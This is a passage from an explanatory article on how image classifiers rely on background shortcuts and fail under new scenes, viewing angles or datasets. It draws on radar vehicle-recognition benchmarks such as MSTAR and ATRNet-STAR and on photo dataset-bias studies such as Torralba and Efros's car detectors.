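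Rescaling reduced the clutter's share, but the networks with many weights still relied on it. Li and colleagues attribute this remaining reliance to texture, the pattern of brighter and darker points in the grass, which rescaling leaves intact. Removing absolute brightness, as Philco's edge filter did for photographs, would therefore not have been enough to eliminate it.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because they depend on what fills the removed region, and an image with a region replaced by noise is as unfamiliar to the network as one with a black region. The outlines also come from three-dimensional models that don't always match the radar image, so some of the vehicle's echo may be counted as clutter. Belloni and colleagues add that pulses that bounce between the vehicle and the ground take longer to return, so their echoes can appear outside the vehicle and carry information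 about its shape. The network could therefore be using echoes from the vehicle in some cases where it seems to rely on the grass.

### Training with the vehicle removed

Shaya's experiment largely avoids that complication. It masked the central 96 by 96 pixels of every image, in both training and testing, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide. At about 20 cm per pixel, the frame starts more than nine metres from the centre of the image. ConvNeXt-Small, a network trained three times from different random starts, averaged 73.3% on these frames and scored 99.1% on whole images.

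The frame may still contain the tip of a tall vehicle's shadow. This probably explains little of the score, because covering a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels, which leaves much more of the shadow visible, gave only 74.9%. The result also doesn't depend on a large pretrained network. A small one trained from scratch scored 80.6% on whole images, 61.8% on the 16-pixel frames and 39.9% on frames eight pixels wide. Pretraining on radar images raised the background score. SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 of them, reached 79.2% on the 16-pixel frames and the same 99.1% on whole images.

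Shaya also ran the opposite, target-only test, training and testing on only the central 64 by 64 pixels, and got 98.5%. Together with the background-only test, this shows that either part of the image can be used to identify the vehicle far better than chance.

Shaya's experiment and that of Belloni and colleagues tested different things, so their results need not conflict. Shaya trained a new network for each kind of masked image, which measures how much information the visible part contains. Belloni and colleagues masked the images only after training, to find out what an existing network used, and that network scored 34% on the target alone and 23% on the clutter alone. Their approach is closer to what a user of the network wants to know, but the result is harder to interpret because the mask is itself a distribution shift. A network that has never seen a vehicle surrounded by black may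 fail because of the black, even if it ignores grass completely. Belloni and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the shadow may have done the least harm because the shadow was already nearly black.

Replacing the clutter with other clutter avoids this difficulty, since the picture still looks like a radar image. When Geng and colleagues made this change in 2023, accuracy on the altered test images fell to between 50% and 60%, according to Shaya. This is probably the best estimate of how much changing the background reduces accuracy. A network trained in the ordinary way on MSTAR gets much of its accuracy from the vehicle, but loses about 40 percentage points when the ground changes.

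It loses them unnecessarily, because the vehicle alone is sufficient. In the woodland example earlier, the ground was the better cue, and giving it up lowered accuracy on held-out pictures by five points. On MSTAR, hiding the ground lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. The ground is also a much weaker cue than the vehicle, so a network that combined the two ideally would depend mainly on the vehicle. In real networks, clutter still receives a quarter to a half of the credit, which fits the finding of Hermann and colleagues that networks overuse cues that are easy to extract. Li and colleagues observed something similar in A-ConvNet, where the clutter's share rose early in training.

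The 98.5% may not come from the vehicle alone, because a vehicle of 40 by 40 pixels fills only 39% of the square that Shaya left visible. The rest is shadow and clutter. Heiligers and Huizing had already dealt with most of this problem by cutting the vehicles out along their outlines, and still got 97.2%, with 77.0% for the shadow alone. A more serious limit is that the test set contains the same individual vehicles as the training set, so the score doesn't show that a network would recognise another T-72.

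### Methods that reduce reliance on clutter

Hiding the ground during training is the simplest remedy, but someone must outline the vehicle in every new image before the network can classify it. Geng and colleagues instead pasted other clutter around the vehicles in the training images. This breaks the link between vehicle and ground, much as photographing more tanks on roads did in the woodland example. Another group trained a network to extract the same features from a vehicle regardless of the surrounding clutter.

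Randomly shifting the vehicle's position in the training images also helps. Belloni and colleagues found that a network trained without such shifts scored about three points lower on MSTAR than one trained with them, and seemed to depend more on the background for the BRDM-2, the BTR-70, the howitzer and the truck. They repeated the comparison on radar images their group had made in a laboratory of model vehicles (a T-64, a T-72 and a BMP-1, each 1.5 to 1.7 metres long), with different backgrounds and turret positions for training and testing. Training on shifted and artificially noisy copies of these images raised accuracy from 78.5% to 92.5%. This larger gain suggests that MSTAR's standard test, in which the background doesn't change, understates the value of such methods, though the added noise means that the two comparisons are not quite alike.

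Dong and colleagues added a second network that weights each feature the first one extracts, to strengthen features of the vehicle and weaken those of the background without masks or pasted clutter. This raised the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 92.8% to 98.6% on the ten types, and from 96.4% to 98.4% in a test on four types at a depression angle of 30°.

Those gains are weak evidence that the method removes the shortcut. The second network learns its weights from the same vehicle labels as the first, and its loss doesn't distinguish background features from vehicle features. If a patch of grass predicts the label, training leads the second network to give it more weight. Dong and colleagues reported higher accuracy on MSTAR's own images, where the grass still predicts the label. A test with exchanged clutter would have been more convincing. The improvement might also come partly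 from the extra network's capacity.

### One T-72 and another

Even a network that ignored the ground could fail on a new tank. MSTAR includes several individual T-72s and BMP-2s, which differ in details such as side skirts and fuel drums. These small differences matter more in radar images than in photographs because a single metal corner can produce one of the brightest points in a radar image.

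Camus and colleagues trained a network on the ten vehicle types, using only one of three T-72s and one of three BMP-2s, then tested it on all three of each. They averaged the results over 100 training runs. The network recognised the T-72 it had trained on 93.44% of the time, and the other two 71.59% of the time on average. For the BMP-2, the figures were 80.45% and 67.65%. MSTAR identifies each T-72 by serial number, and the results depended heavily on which one the researchers had.

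| T-72 used for training | Tested on 132 | Tested on 812 | Tested on S7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 93% | 65% | 65% |
| 812 | 72% | 96% | 72% |
| S7 | 71% | 84% | 91% |

The loss of accuracy between two vehicles depends on which one the network was trained on. A network trained on S7 recognised 812 in 84% of images, but one trained on 812 recognised S7 in only 72%. Networks trained on one BMP-2 even recognised another BMP-2 slightly more often than the one they were trained on.

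Fuel drums and side skirts may not account for the whole 22-point drop. The experiment used whole images, and the clutter results suggest that each tank stood on its own patch of grass, so changing the tank may also have changed the ground. Separating the two effects would require repeating the experiment on the vehicles alone. Dong and colleagues got milder results from a similar test, in which VGG16 trained on tank 132 recognised five other T-72s 90.9% of the time. But that network had only four types to choose from, and its accuracy was also lowest on S7, at 79.7%.

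### Training on simulated radar images

An army can rarely photograph an opponent's tanks from every side, let alone several of each type, so researchers have tried to replace measured images with simulated ones. Simulation also lets them fully control the ground. The usual test collection is SAMPLE, which pairs MSTAR images with simulated versions. Its makers based the simulations on detailed computer models of the actual MSTAR vehicles and, according to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, aimed to make the simulated and measured images as similar as possible.

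Networks trained only on SAMPLE's simulated images had reached 91% on its measured ones. Camus and colleagues argue that this test was too easy, since an army wouldn't have such exact models of the vehicles. When they used measured test images in which the vehicle wasn't precisely centred and added the other T-72s and BMP-2s, the best result fell to 49%.

They then built a training set that matched the real vehicles less closely, using MOCEM, a radar simulator that the company Scalian develops for the French defence ministry. They downloaded one ordinary computer model per vehicle type from the internet and left its errors in place. The simulated bulldozer was 25 cm too wide, the truck had no front winch, and the T-72's turret pointed in a different direction from those on the real tanks. A standard network trained on these images scored 23.5% on MSTAR's measured test images. Training had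 appeared to go well, so the problem would not have shown up before the final test.

Several additions brought the score up to 75%.

| Training method, each row added to those above | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| Standard network, simulated images | 23.5% |
| Random shifts of up to five pixels | 43.1% |
| Random clutter, sensor noise, resolution and missing bright points | 50.5% |
| Adversarial training | 66.7% |
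| A larger network | 73.4% |
| Average of ten networks | 74.2% |
| Average over 20 shifted copies of each test image | 75.3% |

Adversarial training changes each training image slightly, in the direction that most increases the network's error, and trains on the result. The third row uses domain randomisation, which varies everything the engineers can't know in advance in the hope that the real conditions fall within the range. Its gain looks small only because the first two rows assume clutter about as bright as MSTAR's. When the brightness was guessed badly, the network with random shifts scored 25.5%, and randomisation added 25 points.

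This 75% accuracy is much lower than the usual 99%, but the network can't have reached it by recognizing the ground. The simulator drew the clutter at random for every image, regardless of the vehicle, so the network couldn't learn which type stood on which patch of ground in MSTAR. It had to use the vehicle and its shadow, and the simulated vehicles it trained on only approximated the real ones.

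For the two types with several individual vehicles, training on simulated images gave better results than training on real images of a different vehicle of the same type. Accuracy was 77% against 72% for the T-72, and 80% against 68% for the BMP-2. Camus and colleagues take this as a sign that simulated images might compete with measured ones in practice. However, the comparison gives the simulated images an advantage, because the networks trained on them used adversarial training, randomisation and averaging, while those trained on measured images used an older, simpler method. Training on simulated images also worked poorly for some vehicles, with accuracy of 59% for the BTR-60 and only 48% for the BRDM-2.

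## ATRNet-STAR: new scenes, new viewing angles and missing reference images

MSTAR's standard test keeps the ground the same and changes the depression angle by only two degrees, so it can't show how well a network performs in a new place or from a much steeper angle. A team at China's National University of Defense Technology built a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, to replace MSTAR and make both tests possible. More than half of all studies in the field still used MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The new tests are much harder. In one experiment by Shaya, a network recognised 96.8% of vehicles in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% in new scenes.

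### Forty vehicles in five scenes

The collection shows 40 models of civilian vehicle: 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special-purpose vehicles. A radar on a drone circled them at heights of 120 to 400 metres and recorded them at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. It used two frequency bands and four polarisations, which are combinations of the directions in which the transmitted and received radio waves vibrate.

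Two of the five scenes, sandstone and bare soil, are open ground. The other three, a city, a factory and woodland, have buildings and trees that can hide part of a vehicle or cover it with their echoes. The top of a tree is closer to the radar than the base, so the echo from the top returns sooner and appears shifted towards the radar, an effect called layover. The shifted echo sometimes covers a vehicle parked in front of the tree. All 40 vehicle models appear in the city, at the factory and on sandstone, but only 11 appear in woodland and on bare soil.

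Liu and colleagues report that ATRNet-STAR has 194,324 images. Shaya points out that this counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and that the version most networks use has 97,375. The benchmark divides the images in several ways, including these two.

| Split | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68,091 from all five scenes | 29,284 from all five scenes |
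| By scene | 19,584 from sandstone and bare soil | 77,791 from city, factory and woodland |

Liu and colleagues tested ten classification networks on both splits. These are five of them.

| Network | Random split | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 19.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 33.6% |
| LDSF | 88.2% | 29.7% |
| ViT | 76.4% | 12.9% |

The two best networks on the random split scored below 20% on new scenes. HDANet came fifth on the random split but first on new scenes. It learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings during training, which may explain its lead. LDSF, which came second on new scenes, uses the phase of the radar echo as well as its strength.

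The random split is easier than its size suggests. Each time the drone recorded a vehicle, it produced four images, one per polarisation, with the vehicle in the same position and orientation. If the split assigned each image independently, with a 30% chance of going to the test set, the chance that the other three images from a test image's recording also went there was 0.3³ = 2.7%, so about 97% of test images would have at least one image from the same recording in the training set.

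### From helpful background to harmful background

Shaya repeated the MSTAR masking tests on ATRNet-STAR with a square of 80 by 80 pixels and the same type of network, ConvNeXt-Small. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not centred, so the position of the square could reveal the class. To check this, Shaya trained another network on the position of the square alone. The middle column below gives accuracy on held-out images from the two scenes used for training in the scene split.

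| What the network saw | Random split | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Guessing would give 2.5% accuracy, so on the random split the background alone gave 25 times the accuracy of chance. Collecting images in five scenes had not removed the shortcut that Liu and colleagues criticised in MSTAR. The companion images are a likely reason, since a network that recognises a parking place can learn which vehicle stood there.

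On new scenes the same cue did harm, and hiding the background raised accuracy by eight points. This can happen because the network adds up evidence from several cues, as in the woodland example at the start. Suppose the vehicle's echoes give the correct vehicle model a lead of 2 over its nearest rival, and familiar ground adds another 3. In a new scene the ground has no link to any model, but the network still gives the highest ground score to whichever model stood on the most similar ground in training. If that is the rival, and the ground puts it ahead by 3, it wins by 1 overall. With the ground hidden, the correct model keeps its lead of 2.

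The new ground was close to useless for identifying vehicles, with 6.9% identified from the ground and 5.2% from the position of the square. It did harm because the network still gave it weight. In the woodland example, by contrast, the pairing was reversed, so the ground consistently pointed to the wrong vehicle.

Hiding the ground helped in all three new scenes, by 8.6 points at the factory, 8.0 in the city and 3.9 in woodland. Some of this gain may have come from a change in contrast. Shaya stretched the contrast of each image based on its visible pixels, so a bright factory wall could make the vehicle look darker than it had in training. Hiding the wall would restore the vehicle's usual contrast, which could help even a network that ignored walls.

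Whatever the mechanism, the background explains only part of the failure. Accuracy fell by 74 points on new scenes with whole images and by 64 points with only the square around the vehicle. That square still contains a lot of ground, because a typical vehicle's 45-by-45-pixel box fills only 32% of it, so a tighter mask might have recovered more than eight points.

The vehicle's own image also changes, because a building's shadow can remove some of the vehicle's echoes and trees can add others. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), when a vehicle barely stands out from a city or dense vegetation, images of the same vehicle type vary more and different types become harder to separate. Training data collected on open ground contains no examples of these effects.

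The training set was also sparse, with 384 images of each model on sandstone (12 directions × 4 depression angles × 2 bands × 4 polarisations). The 12 directions are 30° apart, while those in the city are 5° apart, so many city images show vehicles from directions absent from training. This probably accounts for little of the drop, since the factory images were also taken from directions 30° apart and accuracy there was only about two points higher. A more serious problem is that 29 of the 40 models appear in training only on sandstone, so the training set doesn't show how their images change with the ground.

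### Pretraining on radar images

ConvNeXt was pretrained on photographs, so a network pretrained on radar images might focus more on the vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) built one such network in *SARATR-X*. They started from weights learned on photographs and continued training on 186,600 unlabelled images from 14 radar collections. They hid patches of each image and trained the network to predict the edges in those patches from the rest of the image.

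They used edges because radar images contain speckle, a random graininess that multiplies the brightness of each pixel. They measured each edge by the ratio of the average brightness on its two sides, because speckle affects the ratio less than the difference. They also mixed many collections to counter the link between vehicle and place known from MSTAR.

On the random split of ATRNet-STAR, models could still often identify the vehicle from the background alone. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 67.5% and ConvNeXt scored 63.3%, although the two were almost equal on whole images (91.3% and 90.8%). SARATR-X had also done better than ConvNeXt on MSTAR's backgrounds. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, and suggests that it learned the texture of the ground by predicting hidden patches, but did not test that explanation.

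SARATR-X was pretrained on 14 collections, including MSTAR, so its pretraining data already contained MSTAR's backgrounds, though without labels. The four-point difference on ATRNet-STAR is better evidence because that dataset was not used in pretraining. But Shaya compared only one radar-pretrained network with one other, used a single training method for each and did not search for the best settings. SARATR-X also required enlarging the images from 128 to 224 pixels a side.

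As on MSTAR, the background-only test measures how much a network can learn from the ground, not how much it relies on the ground when a vehicle is visible. The scene change measures that reliance more directly. Hiding the ground there raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points, from 16.8% to 26.1%, and ConvNeXt's by 8.0 points. Because the difference between these gains is small, the evidence that radar pretraining fails to remove the shortcut is stronger than the evidence that it makes the shortcut worse.

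### The cost of a new viewing angle

In a second experiment, Shaya left the scenes mixed and varied the depression angle. Shaya trained networks on each of the 14 possible combinations of one, two or three of the four angles, then tested each network at the angles left out. Every network trained on 230 images of each vehicle model, divided equally among its training angles, so networks with more training angles did not get more images.

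Networks trained at a single angle had a mean accuracy of 57% on images taken 15° from that angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The entries where the training and test angles match come from held-out images.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
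| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

Across all the training sets, accuracy at a gap of 15° ranged from 37% to 73%, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide to accuracy. Where the gap lies also matters, since moving between 30° and 45° lowered accuracy far less than moving from 45° to 60°.

Simple geometry offers a partial explanation. A steeper view shortens the shadow, by the formula given for MSTAR, and increases layover, which shifts the echo from a roof of height h by h × tan(angle) towards the radar. For a vehicle two metres high, this gives:

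| Depression angle | Length of shadow | Shift of roof echo |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 30° | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 60° | 1.2 m | 3.5 m |

The shadow changes most between 15° and 30°, and the roof echo moves most between 45° and 60°. The networks did best on the step from 30° to 45°, which avoids both large changes. Shaya suggests that shadow, layover and the strongest reflections all change fastest at steep angles. The formulas support this for layover but not for the shadow, and no experiment has separated the causes.

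Adding training angles did not help when the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle stayed the same. With a gap of 15°, mean accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Adding a distant angle could lower accuracy, because the number of training images was fixed and images from that angle replaced some from nearer ones. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% when tested at 45°, but it scored 63.9% when half of its training images came from 15° instead.

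An army that doesn't know which angle it will look from does better to collect images at several angles, because extra angles reduce the gaps. In Shaya's results, training at 45°, the best single angle, gives 62.5% averaged over all four test angles, including those used in training. The same number of images spread over 15°, 45° and 60° gives 71.6%. Spreading them is worse, though, for an army that knows it will always look from 45°.

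More training images from the same angle may not make up for a large change in angle either. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt at 15° on more than twice as many images as Shaya used. It scored 63.2% at 30°, nearly nine points higher than Shaya's network, but 21.3% at 60°, about a point lower. The training methods also differed, so the comparison is approximate.

The direction from which the radar views the vehicle matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues trained networks on images from a 60° sector around the vehicle and tested them on images from the other 300°, and none scored above 29%. Changing the radar's frequency band lowered scores much less, and ConvNeXt still scored 88.4%.

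### Aircraft seen from satellites

A study at the German Aerospace Center found a similar effect of viewing angle with real satellites. In *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery*, Pulella, Sica and colleagues (2024) used 60 images of five airports, showing 1,614 aircraft of four types. They compared a random split with tests on a new airport, a new radar angle and a new season. The angle and season tests used only one airport.

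Each figure is the share of the aircraft of the most common type that one of two networks found. The researchers designed one network, and the other is a standard network called InceptionV3.

| Test images | Researchers' network | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 100% | 99% |
| New radar angle | 45% | 66% |
| Winter, after training on other seasons | 51% | 53% |

At that airport, the nearest training angle was only about nine degrees from the new one. Pulella and colleagues conclude that how the satellite takes the image, above all its geometry, matters more for generalisation than the aircraft's complicated shape.

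Their results suggest that angle has a large effect, but not clearly the largest. InceptionV3 did worse in winter than at the new angle, even though the winter test kept the angle within a narrow range. The researchers attribute the winter losses to the background, since snow around a parked aircraft can be as bright as its tail and fuselage. The angle and winter tests each had only a few dozen aircraft of this type, so more images could easily change the order of the two effects.

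A network can also learn to identify an aircraft by where it is parked. Airlines and air forces often leave aircraft in the same spot or return them to it, so two satellite images taken months apart can show the same type against the same background. Pulella and colleagues suspect that their networks used these backgrounds. The share of aircraft that InceptionV3 found fell from 98% to 85% at an airport absent from the training data.

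### When only some vehicles are missing from the library

Military recognition systems compare new images with a reference library, which usually has gaps. An army might have steep-angle images of most vehicles but not of a rare one. In Shaya's third experiment, 30 of the 40 vehicle models each had 115 training images at each of two angles. The other ten each had 230 training images, all at the first angle. Shaya then tested at the second angle and repeated the experiment until every vehicle model had been in the group without second-angle training images.

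| Training angle → test angle | No model has images at the test angle | The ten missing models, when the other 30 have them | The other 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

The missing models did worse when the library contained the others. In the last row, the network misidentified 89.5% of their images as models that had training images at 60°. These errors make up 98% of all its mistakes on the missing models, compared with the 77% (30 out of 39) expected if it had picked wrong names at random.

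The cause is that, in the training set, the viewing angle helps predict whether a vehicle is one of the ten models. These models supply 2,300 of the 5,750 images (40%) at 15° but none of the 3,450 at 60°, so every image taken at 60° shows some other vehicle.

Using that sign lowers the training loss. Suppose the network is given an image of a truck at 60° and assigns 60% probability to the correct truck and 10% in total to the ten models with no training images at that angle. Moving that 10% to the correct truck lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.36. Every training image at 60° therefore trains the network to give the missing models less probability at that angle. When no model has training images at 60°, the network can't learn this rule, so no model is at a disadvantage.

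The network could still identify some of the missing vehicles. In the 15° → 60° test, it assigned one of the ten missing names to 10.5% of their images, and about 86% of those names were correct (9.0% of all their images). These were probably the clearest images, but they suggest that much of the loss came from the network rarely choosing any of the ten models, rather than from confusing them with each other.

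In *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) found a more extreme version in photographs of animals. They had training pictures for 40 species and only lists of attributes for another ten. One method's accuracy on the ten species was 73.4% when it chose among those ten, and 0.4% when it chose from all 50. The scores for the 40 familiar species tended to be higher, because training had included no pictures of the other ten that would have lowered them.

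To correct this, they subtracted a fixed amount from the score of every familiar species before choosing the highest score. Subtracting more helps the classifier identify more of the unfamiliar species but makes it miss more of the familiar ones. A radar system could apply the same correction to the scores of vehicle models that have reference images at the current viewing angle, though Shaya did not try it.

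Changing which images are missing might also help. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks on toy vehicles, including tanks, and on computer-generated cars, leaving out some combinations of vehicle and viewpoint. When they included more combinations but kept the total number of images fixed, the networks did better on the missing combinations and slightly worse on those already covered. Every vehicle in their training sets lacked the same number of viewpoints. Spreading the gaps in a radar library evenly might therefore harm recognition less than leaving ten models with no steep views.

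If new images can't be collected, the training method could try to carry over what the network learns from the complete models to the incomplete ones. Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla studied this problem in *Domain Generalization for Domain-Linked Classes* (2023), using collections that mix photographs with drawings or come from several sources. They rewarded the network for representing a class the same way across sources, and penalised any difference in error between classes with one source and classes with several. This improved results for classes with only one source by 1.1% to 20.3%, depending on the collection.

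Shaya proposes a rule that needs no new network. The system records the angle at which it takes each image, so it can calculate the gap to the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle model and send the image to an analyst if that gap is large. Shaya describes the errors this would prevent as confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded only which vehicle the networks chose, not their confidence. The networks also had no "unknown" option, so they assigned a vehicle to every image.

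Shaya did not test the rule, and its usefulness depends on which vehicle models the system checks. If it checks only the model that the network predicted, it will miss most of these errors, because the network usually mistakes a vehicle with no reference images at that angle for one that has them. To catch these errors, the system would have to check every model that the vehicle could be. With ten models missing at 60°, it would then send every image taken at 60° to an analyst, unless something else, such as the vehicle's length, had already ruled out those ten.

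## Cars, chairs and other everyday objects tested on a second dataset

Image recognition models perform worse on a second dataset with photographs of everyday objects, as they do with radar images. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained car detectors on six collections of photographs. The detectors scored 72 out of 100 on average on new pictures from the collection they had trained on, and 45 on pictures from the other collections. Later studies found similar drops with modern networks. They also found that the second dataset being harder can cause part of the drop, and that models trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures have much smaller drops.

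### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

Torralba and Efros first trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 image collections a picture came from, a game they called Name That Dataset. They used 1,000 pictures from each collection. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added pictures.

Some difference between the collections was expected because they were made for different purposes, such as showing city streets or single objects. But even when Torralba and Efros cropped images from five collections to show only the cars, a classifier named the right collection for 61% of the crops, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection mostly showed cars from the side, another had many racing cars, and in a third small objects often hid part of the car. Hiding the background, as Shaya did with the radar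 images, would not remove this kind of bias.

Liu and He's *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the game with much larger collections that were meant to be varied. YFCC has 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million from the web, and DataComp has a billion from the web. After training on a million pictures from each, a modern network named the right collection 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

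As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three parts and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise a small enough training set, but it scored about 33% on new pictures, no better than guessing, because there was no difference to learn. The real collections therefore differ in patterns that carry over to new pictures.

### Picture size, content and camera

Researchers disagree about what those regularities are. Liu and He thought that technical traces, such as compression, played a minor part, because their network still scored 68.4% after they shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that networks identify a picture's dataset mostly from its original size. A network needs all its input pictures to be the same size, usually 224 by 224 pixels, and resizing leaves different traces in a picture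 that was originally 100 pixels wide, which is common in DataComp, than in one that was 640 pixels wide, which is common in CC.

To test this, researchers gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. With textures of 640 by 640 pixels, the networks chose CC most often, for 493 to 571 of them. In another test, the researchers shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, and accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

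The textures are good evidence that the networks respond to picture size. The shrinking test is weaker evidence, since shrinking also destroys real detail. Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and conclude that the content of the collections hardly differs. They used DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to convert each picture into a list of numbers, then sorted the pictures into three clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the collections for only 47% of the pictures. But clustering finds the largest differences among pictures, perhaps between people and landscapes, and these may not match the collections even if one collection has far more landscapes than another. A simple classifier trained on the same numbers identified the right collection 66.9% of the time.

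In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) used models to reduce each picture to one kind of information, then trained a new classifier on the results.

| What the classifier received | Right collection named |
|---|---|
| The picture | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Type of object or surface at each pixel | 69.8% |
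| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around the objects | 61.9% |
| The picture's average colour | 48.5% |

A caption contains no pixels, so a classifier that reads captions has little chance of detecting compression or resizing. The content of the collections must therefore differ considerably. For example, YFCC has more outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has more digital graphics. The percentages can't be added up to show how much each difference contributes, because one picture can contain several clues to its source. Size and content are each enough to do much better than guessing.

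Traces of the camera can also interfere with recognising objects. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. For each photograph, they used 47 pretrained networks to search for the other photograph of the same object or scene. Some networks found it almost every time when the remaining photographs in the search came from a different type of camera than the query. When those photographs came from the same type of camera as the query, the success rate of one of these networks dropped below 85%. It sometimes ranked a photograph of a different object from the same type of camera above a photograph of the same object from the other type.

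The effect was strongest in networks trained to match pictures with captions. Ramos and colleagues suggest that these networks are more sensitive because their training doesn't use heavily altered copies of each picture. When they trained one with such copies, it retained less information about how the pictures had been processed.

An object recogniser can work well across datasets even when a classifier scores highly at Name That Dataset. Engineers estimate the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound with a classifier that does the same task, identifying which dataset an image came from. For these collections the estimated distance would be large, so the bound would be weak even for a recogniser that worked equally well on all of them. Measuring how much performance a recogniser actually loses between two datasets requires labelled objects in both.

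### Car detectors on six collections

Torralba and Efros measured that loss for cars and people. They trained each detector on 100 examples of the object and 1,000 of other things, with a standard method of the time based on edge directions. They scored the detectors by average precision. A car detector ranks all the candidate boxes by its confidence that each contains a car, and it scores 100 if every car ranks above everything else. The score falls as other things rank above some of the cars.

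| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 69.8 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 42.6 | 54.7 | 69.4 |
| LabelMe | 61.8 | 67.6 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 53.4 | 67.0 |
| PASCAL | 55.8 | 55.2 | 62.1 | 56.8 | 54.2 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet | 43.9 | 31.8 | 46.9 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 67.8 |
| Caltech-101 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 | 31.4 | 100 | 29.3 |
| MSRC | 28.6 | 17.1 | 32.3 | 21.5 | 67.7 | 74.3 |

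Each column is one test collection. The average falls from 72.4 on the detector's own collection to 44.8 on the others, a loss of 38%. (The paper prints 48%, but its own figures give 38%.) For people, the loss is 36%. The Caltech-101 detector scores a perfect 100 on its own collection and averages 22 on the others.

Torralba and Efros compared each detector's score on its own dataset with its average score on the others, and by that measure the PASCAL detector lost only 4%. This understates its disadvantage, because some of the other datasets were easier. Detectors trained on those five datasets averaged 74.5 on their own pictures, while the PASCAL detector averaged 59.4 on the same pictures, about 15 points lower. It matched the dataset's own detector in one case, MSRC.

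They also trained classifiers to decide whether a whole picture contained a car, and the average drop in performance was larger, at 48%. This may be partly because whole pictures offer more background to rely on. But the two tests used different methods and numbers of examples, so the comparison can't show how much the background contributed.

The pictures without cars matter too. A boat detector can succeed by recognising water unless its training set includes rivers and lakes without boats. To measure this effect, Torralba and Efros kept each collection's cars in the test but drew the pictures without cars from all six collections. Scores fell by 16% to 20% for PASCAL, LabelMe and SUN09. ImageNet's score rose slightly, perhaps because its own pictures without cars were already varied.

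Pictures from another dataset were still useful for training, but much less so. Torralba and Efros found that one LabelMe car was as useful as 0.26 of a PASCAL car for training a detector to find cars in PASCAL. They estimated that a modest improvement on PASCAL would take ten times its 1,250 examples. That would be 12,500 cars from PASCAL, or about 48,000 (12,500 / 0.26) from LabelMe.

### Sales photographs and Street View

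The problem persisted with deep networks. In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Wild*, Gebru, Hoffman and Li (2017) trained one to distinguish 170 types of car, many of which differ only in details. The training photographs came from sales websites, which provide plenty of labelled images at little cost. The researchers then tested the network on the same types of car in Google Street View images.

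| Trained on | Tested on | Type of car | Body type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales photographs | Sales photographs | 73.9% | 92.0% |
| Sales photographs | Street View | 8.5% | 59.7% |
| Street View | Street View | 18.9% | 73.9% |
| Both | Street View | 27.9% | 75.8% |

Accuracy on the type of car fell by 65 points, but training on sales photographs alone explains only part of the drop. The average car covered about 147,000 pixels in a sales photograph and 9,000 in Street View, where it was often blurred or partly hidden. Some Street View pictures may not contain enough detail for anyone to identify the type. Even the network trained on both sources was right only 27.9% of the time, 19 points better than the one trained on sales photographs. The lack of Street View examples therefore accounts for 19 points of the drop, and the other 46 reflect harder pictures or too few labelled ones.

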